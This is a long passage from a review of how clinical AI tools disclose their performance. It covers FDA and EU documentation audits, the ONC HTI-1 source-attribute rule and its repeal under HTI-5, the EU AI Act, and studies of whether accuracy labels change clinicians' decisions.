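Lui and Wang caution that manufacturers submit more to the FDA than the public sees, and that confidentiality rules keep much of it out of the summaries. The FDA may have examined subgroup results even when a summary contains none. Every audit of this kind therefore measures what an outsider can learn about a device, not how thoroughly the FDA reviewed it.

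Lui and Wang also suspect that a summary can contain a lot of technical detail and still leave a reader unable to judge whether the device is fair to different patients. They call this a hypothesis and did not code any summaries to test it. They propose, among other things, a short statement of which populations, sites and equipment the manufacturer did not test. The statement would take little work to write, because the manufacturer already has this information, and it would give a doctor a concrete reason to doubt an output for a patient from one of those groups.

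### Audits of products sold in Europe

European regulators give researchers less to audit. The EU's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class. Most image-reading software falls into lower classes, so researchers have worked from vendors' websites and the scientific literature.

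Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products certified for sale in the EU. They used a questionnaire on matters such as intended use, training data, validation and limitations, and expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The documentation was weakest on training data, ethical considerations and limitations. The sample was small and covered only one specialty and one risk class, so the median could easily differ for other products.

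Publication of studies has improved more than these scores suggest. In 2021 van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers on 100 radiology products on the European market and found none for 64 of them. Only 18 had evidence of an effect beyond accuracy, such as a change in the radiologist's diagnosis or the patient's treatment. A follow-up by Antonissen and colleagues (2025) found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of 173 products.

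But a paper is no substitute for a usable label. About half of the papers in the first review had a vendor employee as an author or had vendor funding. A hospital also has to find the paper, check that it tested the version on sale and decide whether the study's patients resemble its own. The audits looked at whether evidence existed, which is a much easier standard to meet than whether a purchaser could act on it.

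### What HTI-1 required

Many algorithms in health-record software, including the Epic sepsis model, have no FDA summary. A rule from another agency was supposed to give their users more information.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but Medicare's payment rules give hospitals and doctors a strong reason to use certified products. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* page, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use them. In January 2024, ONC published a rule known as HTI-1 (ONC, 2024), which added requirements for "decision support interventions". From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to make 31 source attributes, in nine groups, available to its users. The rule counts a tool as predictive if its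 developer derived it from training data.

| Group | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who funded it, what its output means |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients and users; whether the tool informs a decision or replaces it |
| Cautioned uses | 2 | Known risks, unsuitable settings and limitations |
| Development | 4 | Which patients the training data included and how well they represent the intended ones |
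| Fairness | 2 | How the developer tried to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool, and on which patients |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in internal and external data; studies of patient outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How often the developer monitors the tool; results in local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance |

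Developers also had to manage the risks of each predictive tool they supplied. The risk analysis had to cover validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, according to Healthcare IT News' *ONC inks final health IT certification rule*.

HTI-1 required developers to disclose far more than most FDA summaries contain, but it did not require testing. A developer that had never validated its tool on outside patients, or had no results from local data, could comply by stating that the information was not available. A committee that reads "not available" under external validation has still learned something important about the product and can ask why. But it would not get a figure that nobody had measured, such as the tool's positive predictive value on the hospital's own wards.

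The attributes also left out some facts that a doctor would want. The developer had to say whether the tool used a patient's race, language, sex, age, social circumstances or health assessments as inputs, but it did not have to list all the others. The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders, which is one reason its alerts came late. HTI-1 would not have required Epic to disclose them. The doctor whose patient had a high prostate score would also not have learned from the required disclosures whether the algorithm took the patient's medication into account.

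ONC's 2023 proposal covered every predictive tool that certified software "enables or interfaces with". After many objections, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, ONC limited the disclosure duty to tools that the certified developer supplies as part of its own product. A sepsis score that came with the health record therefore needed source attributes, but one that the hospital built or bought separately did not. Healthcare IT News reports that the final rule also did not require software to warn users when another company's tool lacked source attributes.

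Not everyone understood this limit. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a self-published guide to hospital AI governance, says that hospitals must be able to provide all 31 attributes for a readmission model they built themselves. That is wrong on Hooper Lundy's reading of the final rule. A hospital that followed the guide would have done more than the law required, and the only harm would have been the lost staff time.

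### Where users could find the attributes

HTI-1 did not require developers to display the attributes directly to clinicians. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health-technology association, explains that a developer could display the plain-language descriptions, let the user click through to them, or link to them elsewhere. A nurse who received a sepsis alert might therefore see the score and a small link. Opening the link would take the nurse away from the patient's record to a long page, most of which had no bearing on that patient.

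The attributes were not public either. Developers had to make them available to users of the software, but the only thing they had to post on a public website was a summary of their risk management. Researchers therefore could not audit these attributes as they had audited FDA summaries. It remains unknown how many developers gave figures in the performance group and how many wrote that the information was not available.

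Some of the attributes were required before HTI-1. HIMSS lists the developer, the funding source, a citation and the dates of release and revision among the items that rules already required for ordinary decision support, such as alerts that follow a published guideline. ONC introduced that requirement in 2012, so it was in force while Practice Fusion was showing doctors the alert that an opioid maker had paid for. The record doesn't show whether the company disclosed the payment to any doctor, but the requirement evidently did not stop the arrangement. A disclosure rule protects people only if it is enforced or if someone who can act on the disclosures reads them.

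### The case for repeal

ONC proposed to withdraw the requirements on December 29, 2025, just under a year after they took effect. It gave several reasons.

The first reason was political and did not depend on whether anyone found the source attributes useful. President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and ordered agencies to review what they had done under it. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the attributes more than six months before Biden issued the order, but said the two had similar aims.

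ONC also argued that people were not using the attributes. Developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use them while caring for patients. The agency said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. It also said it knew of no hospital that had removed a poor algorithm, or tested one on local data, because of the attributes. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals and professionals choose and use algorithms.

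In 2024 ONC estimated that transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose more sensitive models. But by the end of 2025 it had found no research showing that the attributes had improved anybody's choice, and it said the benefits were not materialising.

Finally, ONC accepted the complaint that the rule was unfair to developers of certified health records, who had to document their algorithms while technology companies selling similar products outside the certification programme did not. The complaint has substance, since a doctor who asks a language model a question on a phone gets no source attributes. It could also have justified extending the rule to other developers, but ONC said it lacked the legal authority to treat them all alike.

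### The data behind the usage claim

The proposal's only cited source for the statement about clinicians' time and background is a letter of April 16, 2025, from the EHR Association, a trade group of health-record software companies. The letter, written 15 weeks after the requirement took effect, listed rules the companies wanted ONC to remove. The proposal doesn't include a survey, the number of users or a count of how often anyone opened the pages.

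The developers may well be right. Their staff talk to clinicians, and the tests described earlier suggest that many doctors would struggle with the figures even if they opened them. But the companies also bore the cost of compliance. They were probably the only ones able to measure use directly, because a software company can log how often people open a page in its product. Those counts would have been much better evidence than a general statement in a letter.

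ONC also claimed that no public evidence of use existed. This was true of what ONC had found, but it shows little about whether anyone used the attributes. HTI-1 did not require anyone to report use, and only customers could see the attributes in the software. Research also takes longer than a year. Three evaluations of the second version of Epic's sepsis model appeared in 2026, four years after Epic released it. An investigator studying whether the attributes had changed hospitals' purchases would barely have had time to recruit the hospitals before ONC proposed the repeal.

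The claim became stronger as it was repeated. In the proposal, developers said that most clinical users lacked the time or background to engage. In National Law Review's summary of the final rule, developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the repeal, says ONC's reason was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, and agrees with it. If clinicians lack the time to read something, few are likely to read it, but no one seems to have added a measurement between the letter and the essay.

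### The final rule

ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026, and published it two days later. From December 28, it removes the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools and all the source attributes, including the older ones for guideline-based alerts. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that ONC dropped many of its other proposals. It had planned to abolish 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but abolished 14. Objections persuaded ONC to keep some of the other criteria, but not the source attributes.

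*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government estimates savings of $108.1 million a year from 2027, or $1.55 billion in present value. These figures cover the whole rule, so they don't show what the source attributes cost. Without that number, nobody can compare their cost with even a modest guess at their benefit.

Developers may keep their model cards, since ONC notes that ending a certification criterion doesn't require anyone to remove the function from a product. This is reassuring for some criteria, such as the one for family medical history, which ONC removed because nearly every health record already includes that function and customers expect it. But ONC removed the source attributes because hardly anyone seemed to want them. A developer that shares this view has little reason to revise a model card after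 the next update, and an outdated card could mislead readers more than a missing one.

### Objections from hospitals and states

The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, though these covered the whole proposal, not just decision support. The American Hospital Association supported much of the deregulation but asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged. This matters because its members buy the software, and they still wanted the information even though they would have gained from lower software costs if developers had passed on any savings.

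On the last day for comments, the California Attorney General (2026) sent a letter devoted to the model card requirement, comparing it to a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic says a large majority of the comments on this requirement opposed removing it. People who object to a change are more likely to comment, so the comments may not represent wider opinion, but there is no sign that many hospitals asked to be spared the information.

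According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians also objected that ONC was moving the work of vetting AI from developers to them. Only the developer can describe its training data once for all its customers. Without that description, each hospital has to request the information separately or try to reconstruct it, so the repeal makes the public-good problem worse.

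ONC replied to the general complaint about shifting costs that customers probably already pay for these functions in the price of the software. If developers start charging for them separately, customers will at least see what each one costs. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, adds that developers will have more time for their customers' specific needs. But Legal 500 points out that the rule's economic analysis assumes developers will spend the savings on innovation instead of lowering their prices. Hospitals would then take on more of the vetting and pay the same for the software.

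Some commenters argued instead, as Nonalgorithmic does, that the attributes were always intended less for clinicians than for the governance, purchasing and safety teams that decide whether to switch a tool on. Such a team could ask for the attributes before adoption and later compare the promised performance with what the hospital observed.

### What low use by clinicians shows

If clinicians seldom open the attributes, that is strong evidence against relying on the attributes as a bedside safeguard, because a warning can't change a clinician's decision if the clinician never sees it. Nobody should defend HTI-1 on the ground that a doctor would consult 31 items before accepting a sepsis alert, whatever the exact usage figure turns out to be.

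Low use is much weaker evidence about purchasing, because a count of readers gives each of them equal weight. In a hypothetical hospital with 2,000 clinicians, if only the five members of the AI committee read the attributes, fewer than 0.3% of potential readers have opened them. But if the committee rejects a poor tool as a result, its decision affects every patient the tool would have scored. The percentage would be the same if five curious residents had opened the page and done nothing, so it can't show whether disclosure succeeded.

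ONC expected most of the benefits it forecast in 2024 to come from hospitals' purchasing decisions. The $3 billion it forecast depended on hospitals selecting better sepsis models, so evidence about what clinicians do "during care delivery" is barely relevant to it. To show that the forecast was wrong, ONC would have needed evidence about purchasing committees, and it had none that either supported or contradicted the forecast.

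Supporters of the attributes have not measured committees' use of them either. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* makes the attributes a required item when a hospital assesses a clinical AI tool, and claims that the rule led several large academic centres to adopt model cards as their standard format. A checklist shows what its writer thinks committees should collect, but not whether they read the information or have ever turned down a product because of it. Committee members may also have the difficulties with statistics that researchers have found among doctors in general, although a committee, unlike a doctor on a night shift, can recruit a statistician.

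Evidence about the sepsis model gives ONC's pessimism a little support. In August 2025, eight months after the attributes became available, more than 100 organisations were still running the first version, although Epic had offered a better one since 2022. If disclosure were quickly steering hospitals towards more accurate models, fewer might have kept the first version. But published studies had already exposed that version's weaknesses, and switching takes staff time and requires retraining the model on local records, so those hospitals may have lacked the means to switch rather than the information.

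Poor design can also explain low use. The attributes could sit behind a link, mixed general facts with the few that matter for a patient, and sometimes included no performance figure. A clinician who opened the page once and found nothing about the case at hand would have good reason not to return. If design is the problem, that is a reason to give clinicians something shorter, and experiments on label design can test whether it works.

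ONC could easily have collected better evidence without running a trial. It could have required developers to report how often users in different roles opened the attributes, and asked hospitals whether the contents had changed a purchase, a threshold or a decision to switch a tool off. It could also have sampled the attributes to see how many contained external validation. Any of these steps would have tested the claim on which the repeal partly rested.

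### After the repeal

Hospitals can still get the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 attributes in purchase agreements and again with every model update. This is good advice for a large health system with lawyers and a choice of vendors. A small hospital that depends on one supplier may have to accept the standard terms, and hospitals with low margins were already less likely to test their algorithms locally.

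Software exempt from device regulation under the Cures Act must still pass the review test, so Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the case when it says the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal floor for decision-support tools outside FDA review. But developers apply the review test themselves, and no certifying body checks the result, whereas one did check the source attributes.

The essay also describes a case in which the public learned more from records of use than it could have from a developer's description. Medicare is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which software helps decide whether to approve treatment before the patient receives it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. Reviewers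 therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%. The software is used for coverage decisions, not diagnosis, and the figures don't prove that every reversal was right. But a purchaser would want to know how often reviewers disagreed with the software, and that rate can only be calculated if somebody keeps records after deployment.

ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6. Legal 500 expected a proposal, possibly before the end of 2026, but said it was unclear whether the agency would seek new transparency requirements.

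### The European Union's AI Act

The EU is slowly moving in the other direction. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. That includes most software that helps diagnose or treat patients.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. They must also explain how to interpret the output and what human oversight the system needs. Where appropriate, they must include the system's performance for particular groups of people and information about its training and test data.

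Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, and disregard or override its recommendations. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The trial in Pakistan, in which wrong advice misled physicians with AI training, suggests that awareness alone will not be enough. Like the Cures Act, the AI Act concerns what providers enable clinicians to do. It doesn't require proof that clinicians catch a given share of errors.

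Unlike HTI-1, the Act places duties on the hospital. Under Article 26, organisations that deploy a high-risk system must use it according to the instructions and monitor how it works. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. HTI-1 obliged developers to provide information that nobody had to read, but a European hospital will have difficulty following the instructions unless some of its staff have read them.

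| | FDA summaries | HTI-1 source attributes | AI Act instructions for use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can see them | Anyone | Users of the certified software | Organisations that deploy the system |
| Accuracy figures | Often missing | Required for internal tests; developers could mark external results as unavailable | Required, with the metrics used |
| Duty on hospitals to act on them | None | None | Follow them, monitor the system and assign competent overseers |
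| Status | In use | Removed from December 28, 2026 | Due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2028 |

These duties were to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them until August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that most of the Act's high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices, arguing that device law already covers much of what they require.

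Device law already requires instructions for use that describe a product's purpose, performance and remaining risks, so European hospitals have some information in the meantime. But those instructions go to customers, and the vendors in Fehr's audit published little of this information where others could compare products. The AI Act's instructions will also go to customers. Its public database of high-risk systems mainly covers other uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so outside researchers may find it no easier in 2028 to count how many medical products disclose their accuracy.

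## Experiments and user studies on giving clinicians performance information

An algorithm's accuracy figures can help a patient only if they change someone's decision. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of a disease, and an algorithm then flags the patient. The developer reports a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, but the hospital has tested the algorithm on its own patients and found 50% and 80%.

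To revise the 30%, the doctor converts it to odds and multiplies by a likelihood ratio. For a flagged patient, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (one minus the specificity). With the developer's figures, it is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. A chance of 30% means odds of 3/7, and 3/7 × 8 is about 3.43. Converted back to a probability, this is 3.43 / 4.43, or about 77%.

| | Developer's figures | Hospital's own figures |
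| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio if flagged | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Chance of disease if flagged | 77% | 52% |
| Likelihood ratio if not flagged | 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63 |
| Chance of disease if not flagged | 9% | 21% |

A doctor who treats whenever the chance of disease exceeds 60% would treat this patient based on the developer's figures, but would want another test first based on the hospital's figures. A negative result is also much less reassuring under the hospital's figures.

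No label can supply the sensible starting estimate that the calculation needs, or ensure that this estimate rests on different evidence from the algorithm's. The practitioners Morgan and colleagues surveyed usually started far too high. If radiologists estimate 30% from a scan, and then update that estimate with the likelihood ratio of software that read the same scan, they count the same evidence twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own reading. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions did not make them more accurate.

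### Label designs

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards for machine learning in general. They wanted each card to report performance separately for different groups of people. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues describe model cards as a way for developers to communicate with one another that gives doctors little guidance on what to do.

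*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020), from a group at Duke University, introduces a one-page Model Facts label meant to tell front-line clinicians how and when to use a model's output, and when not to. The label has a summary, a table of validation results, directions for use and warnings. Its design borrows from the drug facts box, a table that shows patients a medicine's benefits and harms in plain numbers.

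The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, released its own draft card in 2024. The developer fills in the intended users and patients, known risks, details of the data, and results on usefulness, fairness and safety. The coalition designed the card partly to help developers comply with ONC's source attribute requirements, so it is better suited to a purchaser comparing products than to a nurse responding to an alert.

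The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025, updated February 2026) explains how to read such labels. It sorts questions into five domains: the tool's purpose and users, its training and validation data, risks, performance, and fit with the workflow. It also lists warning signs, such as a developer calling a tool "validated" without explaining how, claiming that it has no notable biases without giving results for subgroups, or relying on a single headline figure. The questions are good, and a doctor can ask them without calculating anything.

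The guide is less helpful with the answers. Its glossary defines supervised learning, but not sensitivity, specificity or AUC. It defines validation data as data that developers use to tune a model, but the guide's advice about external validation refers to tests on separate patients. A doctor who relied on the glossary could mistake a developer's tuning for an independent test. The guide also recommends FDA documents as a source of technical detail, although most of the summaries that Lin and colleagues audited gave no sensitivity or specificity.

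### What clinicians ask for

Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used an AI assistant for grading prostate cancer (*"Hello AI"*, 2019). The pathologists wanted to know about the assistant in general before they considered its output for any one patient. They asked about its training data, its known weaknesses and what its designers had optimised it for. They also asked whether it graded strictly or leniently, much as they would about a new colleague.

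Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. The interviewees described four needs:

- They wanted to know which patients the training data included and excluded, so that they could compare them with the patient in front of them.
- They wanted performance figures with a clinical meaning. An AUC did not tell them whether a model was good enough to act on.
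- They wanted specific limits and warnings. The experts admitted that developers often fill in these sections vaguely, partly because they lack the clinical knowledge to write them.
- They wanted the information inside the software, with a short summary first and details for those who look for them.

Each interviewee also looked at a model card, a Model Facts label and a TRIPOD-AI checklist (a reporting standard for journal articles), all describing the same model. They liked the model card least and the first page of the Model Facts label most. But the label left out the size of the training data and the balance of patient types, both of which the checklist gave. No interviewee thought any one format was enough.

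The comparison can't show which content works best, because the three examples also differed in layout and everyone saw them in the same order. The information clinicians ask for may also not be what they need. One wanted to know the number of patients in the training data to estimate how good the model was, but a model trained on a million unsuitable patients can still be poor. Some interviewees suggested P values because doctors know them, but a P value doesn't measure how often an algorithm is wrong.

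Clinicians in other interview studies also cared about which patients the figures came from. In *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, clinicians discussing a surgical risk score asked how its developers had built it and which populations they had studied it in. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about devices that adjust brain stimulation automatically. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm. Eleven cared mainly about the output, including its safety and whether patients would benefit.

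The clinicians in that study also tended to trust a system whose recommendations matched their own reasoning. Such agreement can be a misleading sign of quality. The first Epic sepsis model, for example, often agreed with doctors because it used their treatment decisions as inputs.

Bjelogrlic and colleagues report that participants in the Geneva workshops ranked human review of automated decisions as the most critical requirement, with 84% supporting it. They ranked it above every kind of information about the algorithm, including the information a reviewer would need.

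### Decisions before and after disclosure

Interviews can't show whether performance information changes clinicians' decisions, and very few experiments have tested this. Researchers who compare doctors with and without AI usually withhold the algorithm's accuracy from the doctors on purpose. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, for example, ten readers used AI to tell colon cancer from diverticulitis on CT scans. The researchers did not tell them the model's sensitivity or specificity and gave them no feedback.

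Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, came closest to testing a label. They asked 32 US physicians to choose between two treatments, called red and blue, for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Each physician chose repeatedly as more information appeared:

1. They saw the results of a randomised trial, which always favoured red, and learned whether the patient would have qualified for the trial.
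2. They saw a machine-learning model's predictions for that patient.
3. They learned whether the model's training data had included similar patients, and how the model had performed in external validation.

Most physicians followed the model before they knew anything about its quality. In a scenario where the patient would have qualified for the trial and the model predicted no benefit from red and worse side effects, 28 of the 32 physicians switched to blue.

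The most informative scenario concerned a patient unlike those in the trial or the model's training data. When the model predicted no benefit from red, 23 physicians switched to blue. The physicians then learned that the training data had not included similar patients. Their confidence fell, but only three of the 32 changed their treatment. Nine changed in another scenario with the same warning. There the model had predicted no survival benefit from red but worse side effects from blue, which gave no clear reason to prefer either, so doubt about the model may have mattered more.

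The study can't establish that the 29 physicians who stayed with their choice were over-reliant. The trial did not apply to this patient either, so there was no correct answer. The physicians had also just committed to a treatment, and people dislike reversing a decision. Hussain and colleagues recommend giving the warning before the prediction, when it might have had more effect.

For three of the patients, the physicians also learned whether the model had reproduced the trial's result on a matched group of real-world patients. Their confidence rose when it had and fell when it hadn't, though the change was statistically significant in only one scenario. Afterwards, 20 of the 32 physicians could not correctly describe this test. They had reacted sensibly to its result without understanding it. That is good enough if someone trustworthy chose the test, but a vendor could choose one that its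 product was sure to pass.

Only 11% of the invited physicians took part. Of the 32 participants, 29 were still in training and none was over 40. More experienced oncologists might have given the model's prediction less weight from the start.

### Accuracy figures on the screen

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomised clinicians to see accuracy figures. The 121 participants were US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each assessed four patients with a sore throat using the Centor score, an established checklist, and then four more using a mock-up of an AI system that read a photograph of the throat.

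The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three AI displays. One gave the system's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, next to those of a rapid strep test. Another showed how much each visible sign contributed to the prediction, and the third showed similar cases.

| | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with contributing signs | AI with similar cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
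| Sensitivity of the clinicians | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Specificity of the clinicians | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Strep-free patients sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

The accuracy figures did not clearly improve decisions compared with the other AI displays. The only significant difference in accuracy among the three displays was that specificity was higher when participants saw similar cases than when they saw contributing signs.

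The large gain over the Centor score partly reflects how the results were displayed. The AI display gave a plain positive or negative, while the Centor display gave a likelihood, which was only 11% to 17% for the patients who had strep. A clinician who read that likelihood correctly would predict that the patient did not have strep, and the study would count the prediction as an error.

A bigger problem is that the AI was always right, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy figures help anyone reject bad advice, which is the main reason for giving them. It also had no group that saw the AI's prediction alone. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, identifies the AI's perfect accuracy as a source of bias and rates the overall evidence on testing decisions as very uncertain.

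Gomez and colleagues treat the lower trust and the extra tests as problems to overcome, but both may have been reasonable responses. Clinicians who have just read that a system misses some infections have reason to confirm a negative result, and these participants did not know that the system would make no mistakes.

### Telling radiologists how accurate they and the AI are

To decide how much to defer to an algorithm, a radiologist needs to know both the algorithm's accuracy and their own accuracy without it. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately*, gave radiologists both figures. The radiologists first diagnosed prostate cancer from MRI scans without AI, then saw an AI prediction and gave a final answer. After a break, they learned their accuracy alone, the AI's accuracy, and their accuracy with its help. They then read more cases with the prediction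 visible from the start.

These radiologists had to pass attention checks on the figures before continuing, so they could hardly have overlooked them. Even so, the feedback did not significantly improve their performance with the AI. They did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, because they rejected too much of its good advice.

The dermatology physicians in Chanda's study had no way to learn that CORA was more accurate than they were. Chen's radiologists did learn this about their AI and still deferred to it too little. But in the second round of Chen's study, the radiologists received the performance figures and also no longer had to give an independent diagnosis first, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. To isolate the effect of feedback, a trial would need to give the figures to half of the radiologists and keep everything else the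 same.

The trial of behavioural nudges described earlier had a more encouraging result. But the physicians received both general information about the tool and warnings about individual cases, so it is unclear how much the general information contributed.

### Confidence in the individual case

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a confidence score can vary from patient to patient. In 2020, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues gave doctors several forms of AI support for diagnosing skin lesions. Gomez and colleagues note that the doctors improved when they saw a probability for each possible diagnosis, but not when they saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant. The fuller list also showed what else the lesion could be, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing the alternatives rather than from knowing how sure the AI was.

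Confidence scores can also mislead clinicians. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested them with 28 clinicians looking for breast cancer. High scores raised trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy, while low scores made the clinicians slower and more cautious. In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists' assessments improved when predictions were close to 0% or 100% but got worse when predictions were uncertain.

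A confidence score is useful only if it is well calibrated, and dataset shift can make it less accurate without changing how it looks to the clinician. Adding information to a display doesn't reliably help. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), clinicians were more accurate with AI than without it, but their accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower with two of the later displays than with the first.

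### Indirect evidence from drugs and from the public

Few trials have tested how clinicians use performance information about algorithms, so evidence from similar disclosures elsewhere is useful. The best evidence for short tables of numbers comes from drug facts boxes. In 2009 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch reported two randomised trials in which US adults saw either drug advertisements with a facts box or the same advertisements with the usual small print. In one trial, 68% of those who saw the box chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of the others. In the other, 72% could state how much a statin reduced risk, compared with 9%.

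Those effects on understanding and choice are large, but the readers were members of the public with time to compare two products, and the box stated the benefit directly. A sensitivity figure is less direct, because the doctor still has to combine it with the patient's starting risk. Mingels and colleagues cite a study by Frey and colleagues in which readers did not understand the performance table on the Model Facts label, even though the label was modelled on the drug facts box.

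Doctors respond to some information about the quality of evidence. In a 2012 trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent internists summaries of invented drug trials, varying each trial's rigour and funding source. The 269 who replied were more willing to prescribe a drug after a more rigorous trial. They were less willing when a company had funded the trial, even if it was rigorous. This suggests that a label could usefully state who tested an algorithm and how, in the terms doctors know from journal abstracts. It also suggests that doctors may apply a simple cue such as funding too broadly.

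In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach (2019) studied how accuracy figures affect the public. Online participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. They followed the model more when its stated accuracy was higher, but the effect depended on the accuracy they then observed. If clinicians behave the same way, their own experience will partly correct an inflated figure. But they would need to learn whether each prediction was right, and doctors often don't find out.

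Readers' opinions of a label are weaker evidence. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment with more than 1,300 people, 84% said that a label about a medical AI device was easy to understand. Such ratings aren't enough, since most of the physicians in Hussain's study used a result that they could not explain afterwards.

### Unread labels

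Clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues expected labels to go unread. They said that they or their coworkers would not have time to study a model, and that users would skip or forget disclaimers. This fits what developers told ONC about its source attributes.

The obvious remedy is to warn doctors at the moment of use, and only when the warning applies. If a model's developers never tested it on patients over 80, the software can display this when the doctor opens the record of an 85-year-old. Some of the AI experts wanted to go further and block such predictions. The clinicians were divided. One pointed out that some people in their 60s function like people over 70, and wanted doctors to decide who falls outside the limits. Others worried that users would tire of pop-ups and dismiss them.

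Warning doctors to consider whether the AI is right does little if they get no new information to judge it by. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, researchers in Japan gave 20 physicians written cases, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses generated by AI. Half of the physicians also had to judge whether each list contained the correct diagnosis, and they were right only 61.5% of the time. This group diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

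Chen's radiologists knew the figures and Hussain's physicians were shown the warning, but neither group changed its decisions much. Even if a hospital got every doctor to open the label, patient care might change little.

### Averages and single patients

The performance figure on an algorithm's label can be correct overall but wrong for a particular patient. Suppose 1,000 men have prostate cancer, and 100 of them take a drug that changes how the prostate looks on a scan. If an algorithm detects 95% of the cancers in the other 900 men and 45% in these 100, it finds 855 + 45 = 900 cancers. Its overall sensitivity is therefore 90%, but a label with that figure would give twice the correct sensitivity for a man taking the drug.

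Subgroup results would reveal this if the developer had thought to look at that drug. Nobody can test every combination of age, illness and medication, so a label should also list the untested groups. For the treating doctor, a statement that the algorithm ignores medication may be more useful than a more precise AUC. Mingels and colleagues describe a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer recurrence in women who have completed treatment, but others used it to help choose the initial treatment. A clear statement of the intended patients could have revealed that mistake, which no accuracy figure would have shown.

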